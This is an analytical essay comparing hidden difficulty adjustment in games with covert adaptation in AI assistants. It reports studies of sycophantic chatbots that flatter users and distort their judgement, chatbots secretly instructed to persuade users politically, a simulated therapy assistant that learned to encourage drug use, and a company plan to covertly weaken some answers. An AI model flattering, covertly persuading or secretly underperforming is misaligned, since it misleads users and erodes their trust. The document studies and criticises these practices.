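To get the highest score, a player should bet 7 whenever she thinks her chance is better than even and 1 whenever she thinks it is worse. A player who correctly estimates her chance at 55 percent and bets 7 will look overconfident by 45 percentage points. This distortion is largest near an even chance, which is where DDA tends to keep players, so a slightly optimistic player can appear very optimistic.

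People also like betting on themselves. In the experiment in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, participants reported beliefs about their own performance 18 percent higher than their true beliefs, because they valued having control over the result. At least 68 percent of what researchers would usually call overconfidence was deliberate overstatement. This preference should have raised the bets under both random and adaptive difficulty, so it doesn't easily explain a difference between them. But the bets may overstate how overconfident players were in either case.

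### Help and practice

Doing well in an adjusted game doesn't show that a player has learned anything. In Robb and Zhang's experiment, players of the adaptive game performed better than the others, but the game had been adjusting to them the whole time. To find out whether help has improved someone's skill, researchers have to test that person without the help.

Gutwin, Vicencio-Moreira and Mandryk (2016), in *Does Helping Hurt?*, examined how aiming assistance affects skill development in a first-person shooter. Assistance could slow learning, because a player whose gun drifts onto the target by itself gets less practice at aiming. But it could also help beginners who would otherwise die within seconds, because staying alive longer lets them fire more shots and so get more practice.

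Experiments with students have found both results. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave AI tutors to nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The trial ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms, each of which had four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

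In each session, pupils first solved practice problems and then took an exam without any help. During practice, one group had only their notes and textbook. Another also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like the standard ChatGPT of the time. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with instructions that drew on teachers' input and were meant to protect learning.

| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
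|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | about the same |

These figures are relative changes, not marks. If pupils without AI had averaged 40 out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, those with GPT Base would have averaged 59 in practice and 33 in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor 91 and about 40.

Pupils often asked GPT Base for the solution and copied it. Bastani and colleagues report that these pupils did not think they had learned less or would do worse in the exam. Pupils using GPT Tutor more often asked for help with a step or tried an answer themselves. The tutor thus removed the harm, but their far better results in practice did not carry over to the exam.

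The comparison doesn't show which part of GPT Tutor's design protected the pupils. The teachers' input may have made it more accurate as well as less likely to give away answers. PsyPost reports that GPT Base was right only 51 percent of the time, so some pupils may have copied faulty methods. Today's far more accurate models would largely remove that problem but make copying more tempting.

Unrestricted AI doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test they took without it, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The gain was still there a week later. AI hardly improved the essays students wrote with it, but a week later those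 students wrote more relevant and better-styled essays without it than the other group did. This improvement was larger among those who had used AI to explain concepts.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem. In the maths classes, the exam tested problem solving, and copying a solution let pupils skip practising it. An AI that explains the facts to someone new to a topic can help them learn without doing all their thinking. The students who asked for explanations may also have been more interested in the topic, so asking for explanations may not have caused their larger gains.

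Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), who ran randomized trials with 1,222 people, blame such problems on what developers optimize for. A mentor keeps track of someone's progress and may hold back an answer so that they learn to find it themselves. Current AI systems give instant, complete answers and never refuse except for safety reasons, which makes them "fundamentally short-sighted collaborators". GPT Base gave the maths pupils what they asked for, so a developer who relied on their approval would have had little reason to change it.

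### Advice that takes the user's side

An agreeable assistant can also affect how someone judges a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit post. Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, make things better or change their behaviour.

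In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions or to disapprove of them. The endorsing version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

| Effect of agreement, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
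|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |

So people preferred the advice that made them less willing to apologize. In their messages, half of the participants who had read an agreeable reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

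In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants had little idea that the chatbot was flattering them. They described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disagreeing one. Those who thought their chatbot was objective were also more strongly influenced by its agreement.

In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its advice lower, but the agreeable reply affected their judgement just as much. So disclosing that advice comes from an AI doesn't protect people from flattery. Disclosing the flattery itself might, since a compliment has little effect once people know it is insincere. Cheng and colleagues propose such warnings but didn't test them. They didn't tell participants in the live chat how they had instructed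 the chatbot until after collecting the ratings.

The live chat experiment compared a chatbot that sided with the user with one that disapproved, which makes the effect of flattery hard to isolate. According to the preprint, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right, and the disapproving chatbot may have misled them. The imagined disputes avoided this problem because readers had already judged them, but participants had less at stake. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral adviser because people often took neutral replies as approval.

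The direction of the effect is therefore well established, at least for intentions measured right after the advice, but its size isn't. Someone whose friend listens without taking sides might end up closer to the flattered group than to the criticized one.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on people's opinions, with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. They also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. People liked these chatbots, largely because they felt validated, and did not recognize the sycophancy.

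However, a stronger political opinion isn't necessarily a more mistaken one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) used a task with a correct answer, in which 557 people tried to discover a rule. Some got feedback that confirmed their guesses, some got feedback that could disprove them, and some used an unmodified GPT model. The researchers predicted that people using the unmodified model would find the rule less often than those who got disconfirming feedback, but would gain more confidence.

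An invented example shows how an agreeable assistant could have this effect without stating anything false. The hidden rule is "even numbers up to 100", but the user suspects "multiples of four up to 100". She asks for examples, and the assistant picks only numbers that fit her guess, such as 8, 20 and 64. If she assumes it chose them at random from the numbers that obey the rule, each one doubles the odds in favour of her guess, because there are 25 multiples of four and 50 even numbers. If she first thought the two rules equally likely, after five such examples she thinks her guess is 32 times as likely as the true rule, which makes her 97 percent sure of it. Her only mistake was to assume that the assistant chose the examples at random.

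Most of these experiments involved a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which followed a representative American sample for three weeks. Sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional support and raised their esteem, but over time it made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. If this effect lasts, people may start to find it tiring to talk to a friend who sometimes disagrees, even if their chatbot has never given them bad advice about a quarrel.

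### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An assistant that can secretly flatter its users might also be able to secretly change their politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 American voters. They built a chatbot service using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had people use it for four weeks before the experiment began.

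For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

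The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect on the vote could be zero.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the topic, even though the researchers used a news story and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy after the first five weeks. Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert and open effects. After adjusting for it, the effect among people who received a covert argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short.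 In a typical conversation that contained one, the sentences naming the policy totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing may account for more of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas many covert arguments were days or weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. This figure is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined who was in this group.

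On a five-point scale, participants with the covert chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased than other participants rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they had trusted it and used it about as much as others did. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary users might notice less persuasion or bias.

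These results are reassuring about a company that wants to slip one political message into everyday conversations, but much less so about sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening, because the user brings up the quarrel or opinion herself, and the assistant agrees with a view she already holds.

In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to give some participants a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The initial effect was about five times that of the campaign on basic income, though this ratio is rough because the issues and questions differed. The result suggests that an undisclosed slant can have a real effect when the whole conversation is about the topic.

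Pleasing users and persuading them can also require opposite behaviour. Velez and colleagues generated replies to messages from the covert group under both the covert and the open instructions. A reward model that predicts users' preferences scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. Training on user approval would therefore tend to discourage open argument, which changed the most minds.

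### What the experiments share

Overconfident players, maths pupils who copied answers and people who mistook flattery for objectivity all misjudged their situation. In each case, the system that helped or pleased them also supplied much of the information they used to judge themselves. A developer who asks such users whether a product has helped them will therefore get an unreliable answer.

The sizes of the effects cannot be compared because the tasks differ too much. An overconfident player loses a few points and learns of the mistake within seconds, whereas someone who decides not to apologize may never learn that her friend was waiting for an apology. Bets on the next puzzle and ratings of who was right in a quarrel also have no common scale.

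The copying that hurt the maths pupils has no close equivalent in difficulty adjustment, because players must still finish the easier level themselves, whereas a chatbot can do the homework for the pupil. Aiming assistance comes closer because it performs part of the action the player is trying to learn.

The experiments also differ in how far the systems adapted to each person. DDA changed the challenge as each player won or lost. Cheng and colleagues instead assigned people at random to a chatbot that agreed or one that disapproved, so their results show how flattery affects people in general. To learn whether covert adaptation adds to the harm, researchers could compare an assistant that flatters everyone with one that flatters only the users who respond to it.

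## Unannounced changes to deployed assistants

Companies also change commercial assistants for only some users, and those users have sometimes had to discover the changes themselves. In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, the companies wanted to reduce risk, delay or cost. None of these companies is known to have made an assistant more flattering to selected users without telling them.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

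On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The plan was part of an effort to respond better to people in mental or emotional distress.

According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's account, someone reported on X on September 27 that ChatGPT was silently sending some messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety router. Turley said that ChatGPT might switch models temporarily when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", that it decided this for each message, and that it would name the active model if the user asked (statement reproduced in Willison,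 2025).

That is a weak form of disclosure, because a user has to suspect a switch before she thinks to ask about it. Paying subscribers were especially annoyed, since they had picked a particular model from a menu. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the menu "basically UI theater" and notes that users couldn't turn the routing off.

They also disagreed with OpenAI about what it had announced. The Decoder reported that the company had first described the router as a safeguard for "acute distress" and that Turley had now extended it to any sensitive or emotional topic. The summary at the top of the September 2 announcement already used the broader phrase "sensitive conversations", so OpenAI had disclosed the general policy, but it hadn't told anyone when the policy applied to them.

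The routing was covert adaptation, because it depended on what a message suggested about the user's state of mind, but it was also meant to protect the user. Turley defended the router rather than withdrawing it. Users might like the more careful model less and still be better off with it, but neither the complaints nor Turley's statement shows whether they were.

### Flagged accounts in Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI did something similar in Codex, its programming assistant. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company classed as having high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but warned that some legitimate security work might be rerouted.

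On February 12, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on a programmers' forum, that Codex had become much slower that afternoon and felt very different. He turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the record of a reply. He later wrote that the problem had returned even though he had verified his identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

His log is good evidence that another model answered him, though it doesn't show why. OpenAI's documentation confirms that the company was rerouting people. A software fault apparently caused some of the flags, so some people got the weaker model even though the safeguard wasn't meant to catch them.

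OpenAI started rerouting before it could tell everyone affected. At first, only an early test version of the Codex command-line program showed a notice, and the company promised notices in its other versions within days. It also planned to move, in most cases, from checking whole accounts to checking single requests. Under an account-level check, a programmer whose security test looks suspicious may also get weaker help with an unrelated website.

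A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted a policy that would give clearer notice to people who connected their own software to the model: a blocked request would return an error naming the cybersecurity rule. The same user suspected OpenAI of secretly testing different Codex models on subscribers, but gave no evidence. For its later cybersecurity models, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*.

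### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, were harder to explain because users reported different symptoms. Anthropic eventually traced them to three changes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits and lower use of users' allowances | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
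| Earlier reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper and faster restarts | A bug kept deleting it on every later turn |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy answers | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic made the first change, a new default of medium effort, knowing that medium had scored slightly lower in its tests. An in-product message told users about the new default, and they could change it back. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, is therefore only partly right to describe the changes as quiet. Anthropic made the setting more prominent after the first complaints, but most users still kept the default. Some may have been content with it and others may not have noticed, so an announced change can affect almost as many people as a hidden one.

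The second problem was a bug that made Claude Code lose the record of its reasoning, which it normally keeps so that it can refer back to why it made earlier edits. It carried on working, but became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes that the bug also used up people's allowances faster, because its servers had to reprocess text they would otherwise have stored. The third change was intentional, but it lowered quality unintentionally. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, and only a broader set of tests revealed a 3 percent drop in one evaluation.

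An individual user could hardly have measured a drop of that size. If the success rate fell from 70 to 67 percent, she would need to record about 3,800 tasks before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Anthropic had the same difficulty on a larger scale. It began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

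The three changes also don't explain some of the complaints. None of them was in effect between April 10 and April 16, except perhaps for people who hadn't installed the repair. Anyone who noticed a sudden decline that week was probably reacting to something else, such as a run of harder tasks.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the underlying model was unaffected. This supports Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models, but only if "model" excludes the settings and instructions that subscribers use along with it. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on April 23. It also promised wider tests of each change to Claude Code's instructions and slower releases of any change that might make the assistant less intelligent.

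### A hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Less than two months later, Anthropic announced that it would deliberately weaken some answers. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. One passage, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), concerned requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them.

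Fable openly passed flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. It would answer requests about AI development itself, but less effectively, and users would not see that anything had changed. Anthropic said it could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, or adding a small set of extra trained parameters.

The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. For most people the risk was therefore tiny. If all the affected traffic came from a tenth of a percent of organizations, and they sent an average number of requests, the limit would have applied to

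0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than the average, which would lower that share. But if it were right, and if Fable also gave bad answers to 10 percent of ordinary requests, then about four fifths of the bad answers these organizations received would have been deliberate (30 out of every 37). Their engineers would have had no way to tell a deliberate failure from a mistake, and might have dropped a good idea because Fable couldn't make it work.

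Anthropic imposed the restriction to avoid the risk of speeding up developers who build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. In its *System Card* (2026), the company admits it is uncertain how severe the danger is.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for the secrecy in a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could be narrower, affect fewer innocent requests and be ready sooner. Game designers similarly worry that players will exploit an adjustment they can see.

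Goldman quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the covert loss of access "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected instead that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while hampering others who tried to do the same. Telling users about the restriction could address the complaint about secrecy, but not Howard's. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treats the restriction as legitimate but hiding it as a serious mistake.

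Anthropic apologized on June 10 for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. It would send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice each time, and give programmers using the model through their own software a reason for each refusal. The company warned that it might flag more innocent requests while it refined the system. It replaced the passage in the system card the next day and recorded the change in the card's changelog.

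Visible safeguards can also lower performance. In 20.9 percent of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5's safeguards triggered a refusal and Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88 percent for Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards. These results cover all of Fable 5's safeguards, not just the one for AI development.

The case for hiding the AI development safeguard looks weaker in retrospect. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists AI development among the categories with the fewest false alarms as of September 2026, although the safeguard had by then been visible for months. The company also charges for blocked requests in those categories, even when the block comes before Claude has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attempts to find gaps. The fee serves part of the purpose that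 secrecy was meant to serve, though some people pay it for innocent requests.

Users of Fable now see a notice when the model changes and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. If they turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The notice can still be puzzling because the safeguards check everything Claude reads, including files, search results and its memory of the user, so text the user didn't write may trigger a switch to a weaker model.

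### The developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both reject flattery in the public documents that set out how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant shouldn't change its position merely to agree with the user, and the facts it gives shouldn't depend on how the user phrases a question. Anthropic published a new version of its equivalent, Claude's constitution, in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their real interest. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not because they feel compelled.

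Under the constitution, Claude may decline all or part of a task without explaining why, but it must be open about declining. It must not give a watered-down answer while pretending to have done its best, which the constitution describes as a form of dishonesty. Under the Model Spec, an assistant should be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions.

Fable's first safeguard would have given users the kind of answer that the constitution forbids. But Claude wouldn't have chosen to hold back; Anthropic's software would have made it less capable from outside. Read literally, the rule covers only the model's conduct, so the company could do the same thing by other means. That is a poor distinction for users, who would get the same weakened answer either way.

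The Model Spec goes a little further by including commitments from OpenAI itself. The company commits to being transparent about significant further changes to how its models behave in consumer products such as ChatGPT. This supports announcing a safety router, but doesn't clearly require a notice each time the router switches models. Turley defended the router by saying that OpenAI wanted every answer to comply with the Model Spec. A user could accept that both models follow the same rules and still want to know which one she is talking to.

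### What the law requires

Laws on chatbots mostly require companies to disclose that a person is talking to a machine, but seldom how the machine adapts to that person.

| Law | Date it applies from | Most relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Bans certain harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | People must be told they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
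| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | May 2025 | Limits advertising and the use of what people write to target it |
| New York's law on AI companions | November 2025 | Users must be reminded that the companion isn't human |
| California's law on companion chatbots (SB 243) | January 2026 | Users must be told it is an AI if they could reasonably be misled |

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on covert adaptation. It bans techniques that work below a person's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, but only if they seriously impair her ability to make an informed decision and lead her to one she wouldn't otherwise have made. They must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Silently switching a distressed user to a more careful model would hardly meet these conditions. Giving an AI engineer a weakened answer might change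 her decisions, but significant harm would be difficult to show.

The simulated therapy assistant that learned to encourage drug use among vulnerable users is a much better fit, but it is still arguable whether the word "purposefully" covers a model that learned to manipulate people without anyone planning it. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, but it doesn't list gullibility, a trait given to some of the simulated users.

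Among the American laws, Utah's deals most directly with adaptation. With limited exceptions, it bars companies from using what someone tells a mental health chatbot to decide which advertisements to show them or how to present them. It doesn't stop the chatbot from becoming more agreeable in response to the same information. New York and California require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California also requires regular break reminders for users known to be minors. Neither state requires companies to tell users when they change the model behind a conversation.

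An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep people using them, but the legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill.

General consumer law may therefore offer more to a subscriber who chose one model and received another. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which include omitting facts that would matter to a customer's decision. Much would depend on what the company had promised, as it did in the case against Papaya. If a firm advertises access to a particular model, someone can check that claim against its logs, but a firm that promises only a helpful assistant can change almost everything about the product without breaking its promise.

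## Where the comparison between games and assistants holds and where it fails

Someone who wants to apply the experience with games to AI assistants might argue as follows:

1. Hidden adjustment can please users.
2. What pleases users can differ from what serves them.
3. Users who discover the adjustment lose trust.
4. Assistants share these features with games.
5. Therefore, assistants should not adapt covertly in order to satisfy their users.

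The premises only describe what happens, so a conclusion about what companies should do needs a further premise, for instance that a company shouldn't put a user's interests at risk to win her approval unless she has agreed to it. Without that premise, a company could respond to the worry about lost trust by hiding the adjustment better, as Papaya did when it made its bots look more human.

### Pleasing, serving and finding out

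Hidden difficulty adjustment pleased players in the laboratory, though telling them about it seldom spoiled the effect. Agreeable assistants please people too, but only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave 398 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. In a test that repeatedly pressed the models to change their answers, the accurate version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 percent. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

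A company may therefore gain little by adding flattery to a model that already agrees readily. However, each version followed the same instructions with every user. If extra flattery pleases some users and irritates others, the average rating may not change, but a model that learned which users wanted flattery could still raise its ratings.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that a pleasing assistant can also serve people. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations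 closer together if they had chatted than if they had not. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the effect, 82.3 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

The participants seem to have learned enough from the chatbot's facts and counterarguments to make up for its slant. But this result comes from comparing the chatbot with no advice. A more sycophantic version brought people together less, and they found it less useful and less enjoyable, so a less sycophantic adviser than the standard one might have helped more. Pleasing users probably serves them most often when they lack information, and less often when they mainly want a verdict on themselves, as in a quarrel where they were in the wrong.

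Seeing what a chatbot has inferred about them doesn't always make users trust it less. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel showing what the chatbot has inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. TalkTuner reads these inferences from the internal activity of a Llama 2 model instead of asking the model for them. Ten of the 19 people who tried it linked their trust to the accuracy of the inferences, and trusted the chatbot more when they were correct. Others trusted it less once they saw it stereotyping them. Three noticed that they got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

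What people discover thus matters more than the discovery itself. Someone who learns that an assistant flatters them and trusts it less has corrected a mistake. Fear of discovery also gives companies only a weak reason to avoid flattery, because it is hard to notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. The vast majority couldn't tell the chatbots' styles apart, and they rated both as helpful and reliable.

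### What players consent to

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that assistants share the relevant features of games, because people agree to different things when they play and when they ask for help. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she accepts a rule against it because without such rules there would be no golf. Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude. He wrote that in any other activity, people regard adding unnecessary obstacles as "decidedly irrational" (quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”*, 2026).

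This acceptance gives a game designer a good deal of freedom. A *Crash Bandicoot* player has agreed to run from a boulder. Under Suits's definition, the obstacle has to be unnecessary but needn't be hard, so she is still playing a game if the designer slows the boulder.

Whether a player would accept hidden help depends on why she plays. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) distinguishes achievement play, where people want the win or what follows from it, from striving play, where they try to win for the sake of the struggle. He imagines turning down free racquetball lessons because they would spoil his evenly matched games with his wife. A striving player like him has reason to welcome software that keeps a match close, but an achievement player has reason to object, since secret help devalues the win she wanted. According to the "difficulty view" that Gingerich (2018) discusses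 in *Freedom and the Value of Games*, games are good because they are difficult. If so, secretly making a game easier could reduce its value for both kinds of player.

Playing a game doesn't prove that someone has consented to its rules. In *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, Reiland argues that the contestants in the television series *Squid Game*, who must win children's games or die, are playing even though they don't accept the rules voluntarily. On his account, it is enough that somebody puts the rules in force to make the game possible, and players needn't know all of them. A designer can therefore say that a player was still playing when the odds secretly changed, but can't infer that she agreed to the change. Nguyen also rejects Suits's definition of games as complete, because some role-playing games seem to involve no obstacles at all.

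Unlike a player, someone who asks an assistant for help with a tax form is engaged in what Suits called technical activity: she wants an efficient way to reach a goal outside the conversation. She hasn't accepted a worse answer for the sake of the activity, so a company can't rely on the permission that players give to game designers. That makes covert adaptation harder to justify in an assistant than in a game.

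The difference depends on what people are using the product for, rather than on whether it is a game or an assistant. People also use assistants for role-play and quizzes, and Papaya's customers wanted to win prize money as well as play solitaire.

### Benevolent deception

The argument's conclusion would forbid some concealment that helps people outside games. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) defines benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. One of Adar's examples, recounted in Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, is the telephone network of the 1960s. When its switching equipment made a mistake, it connected the caller to a wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again.

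A better example is the arm rehabilitation robot Adar described in Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*. A patient who moved his arm 10 degrees yesterday reaches 10 again today, but the robot reports 9. He thinks he can do better, tries harder and reaches 11.

The patient wants to recover, and the false reading helps him. The telephone callers were spared an error message, but they blamed themselves for the company's fault. Both cases could count as benevolent deception, because the definition depends on the developer's aim and doesn't specify who decides whether the user has benefited. A company could defend a flattering assistant the same way, by pointing out that users enjoy it and come back.

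Critics have other objections besides the risk of misjudging the benefit. An essay on the website Deceptive Patterns rejects the common defence that all design is manipulation and that manipulation is ethically neutral. It argues that a manipulator uses people for his own ends, undermines their consent and hides his intent. Ralf Risser, head of the Viennese traffic research institute FACTUM, thinks pedestrians now know about crossing buttons that do nothing, and that their resentment outweighs the benefits.

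Adar shares some of these doubts. He told Vice that it would be ethically questionable for a company to decide what kind of person someone should be and deceive them into becoming that person. He finds deception more acceptable when it serves a goal the person has chosen. But asking for the person's permission reveals the deception, which may then stop working.

A patient could partly avoid this problem by agreeing at the start that the robot may under-report some readings, without learning which ones. Valve similarly told players about the AI Director in *Left 4 Dead*, but they still couldn't predict what it would do. The patient can't fully trust any single reading under this arrangement, so he would need an accurate record afterwards to judge his recovery.

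### Three examples

Whether a hidden adaptation is acceptable depends on what the user does with the result, who else it affects, whether the user would agree to it, and whether anyone could catch a mistake. These factors differ across three adaptations an assistant might make, each of which has a counterpart in games.

| | Simpler wording for a novice | Softened criticism of a business plan | Silently easier practice test |
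|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart in games | *Crash Bandicoot*'s slower boulder | *XCOM 2*'s false odds | An exercise game that quietly gets easier |
| Does she rely on it as a fact? | On the content, but not the wording | Yes, on the verdict | Yes, on the score |
| Does it affect others? | Seldom | Yes: partners, lenders, employees | Sometimes, as with a trainee nurse's patients |
| Would she agree if told? | Probably, if she is a novice | To a kinder tone, but hardly to a weaker verdict | To easier questions, but not to an inflated score |
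| Can anyone check? | Yes, by asking for a fuller version | Hardly, until the money is spent | Yes, with a past exam paper |

Simpler wording is harmless only while the content stays the same. When the TalkTuner researchers asked their chatbot how to get to Hawaii, it suggested direct and connecting flights. After they changed its model of the user to someone of low socioeconomic status, it answered that no direct flights were available. A participant who made the same change while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary. After six turns of conversation, the chatbot's inferences about users' age, gender and education were correct only 78 percent of the time, so an expert who writes casually might get a beginner's answer without knowing it.

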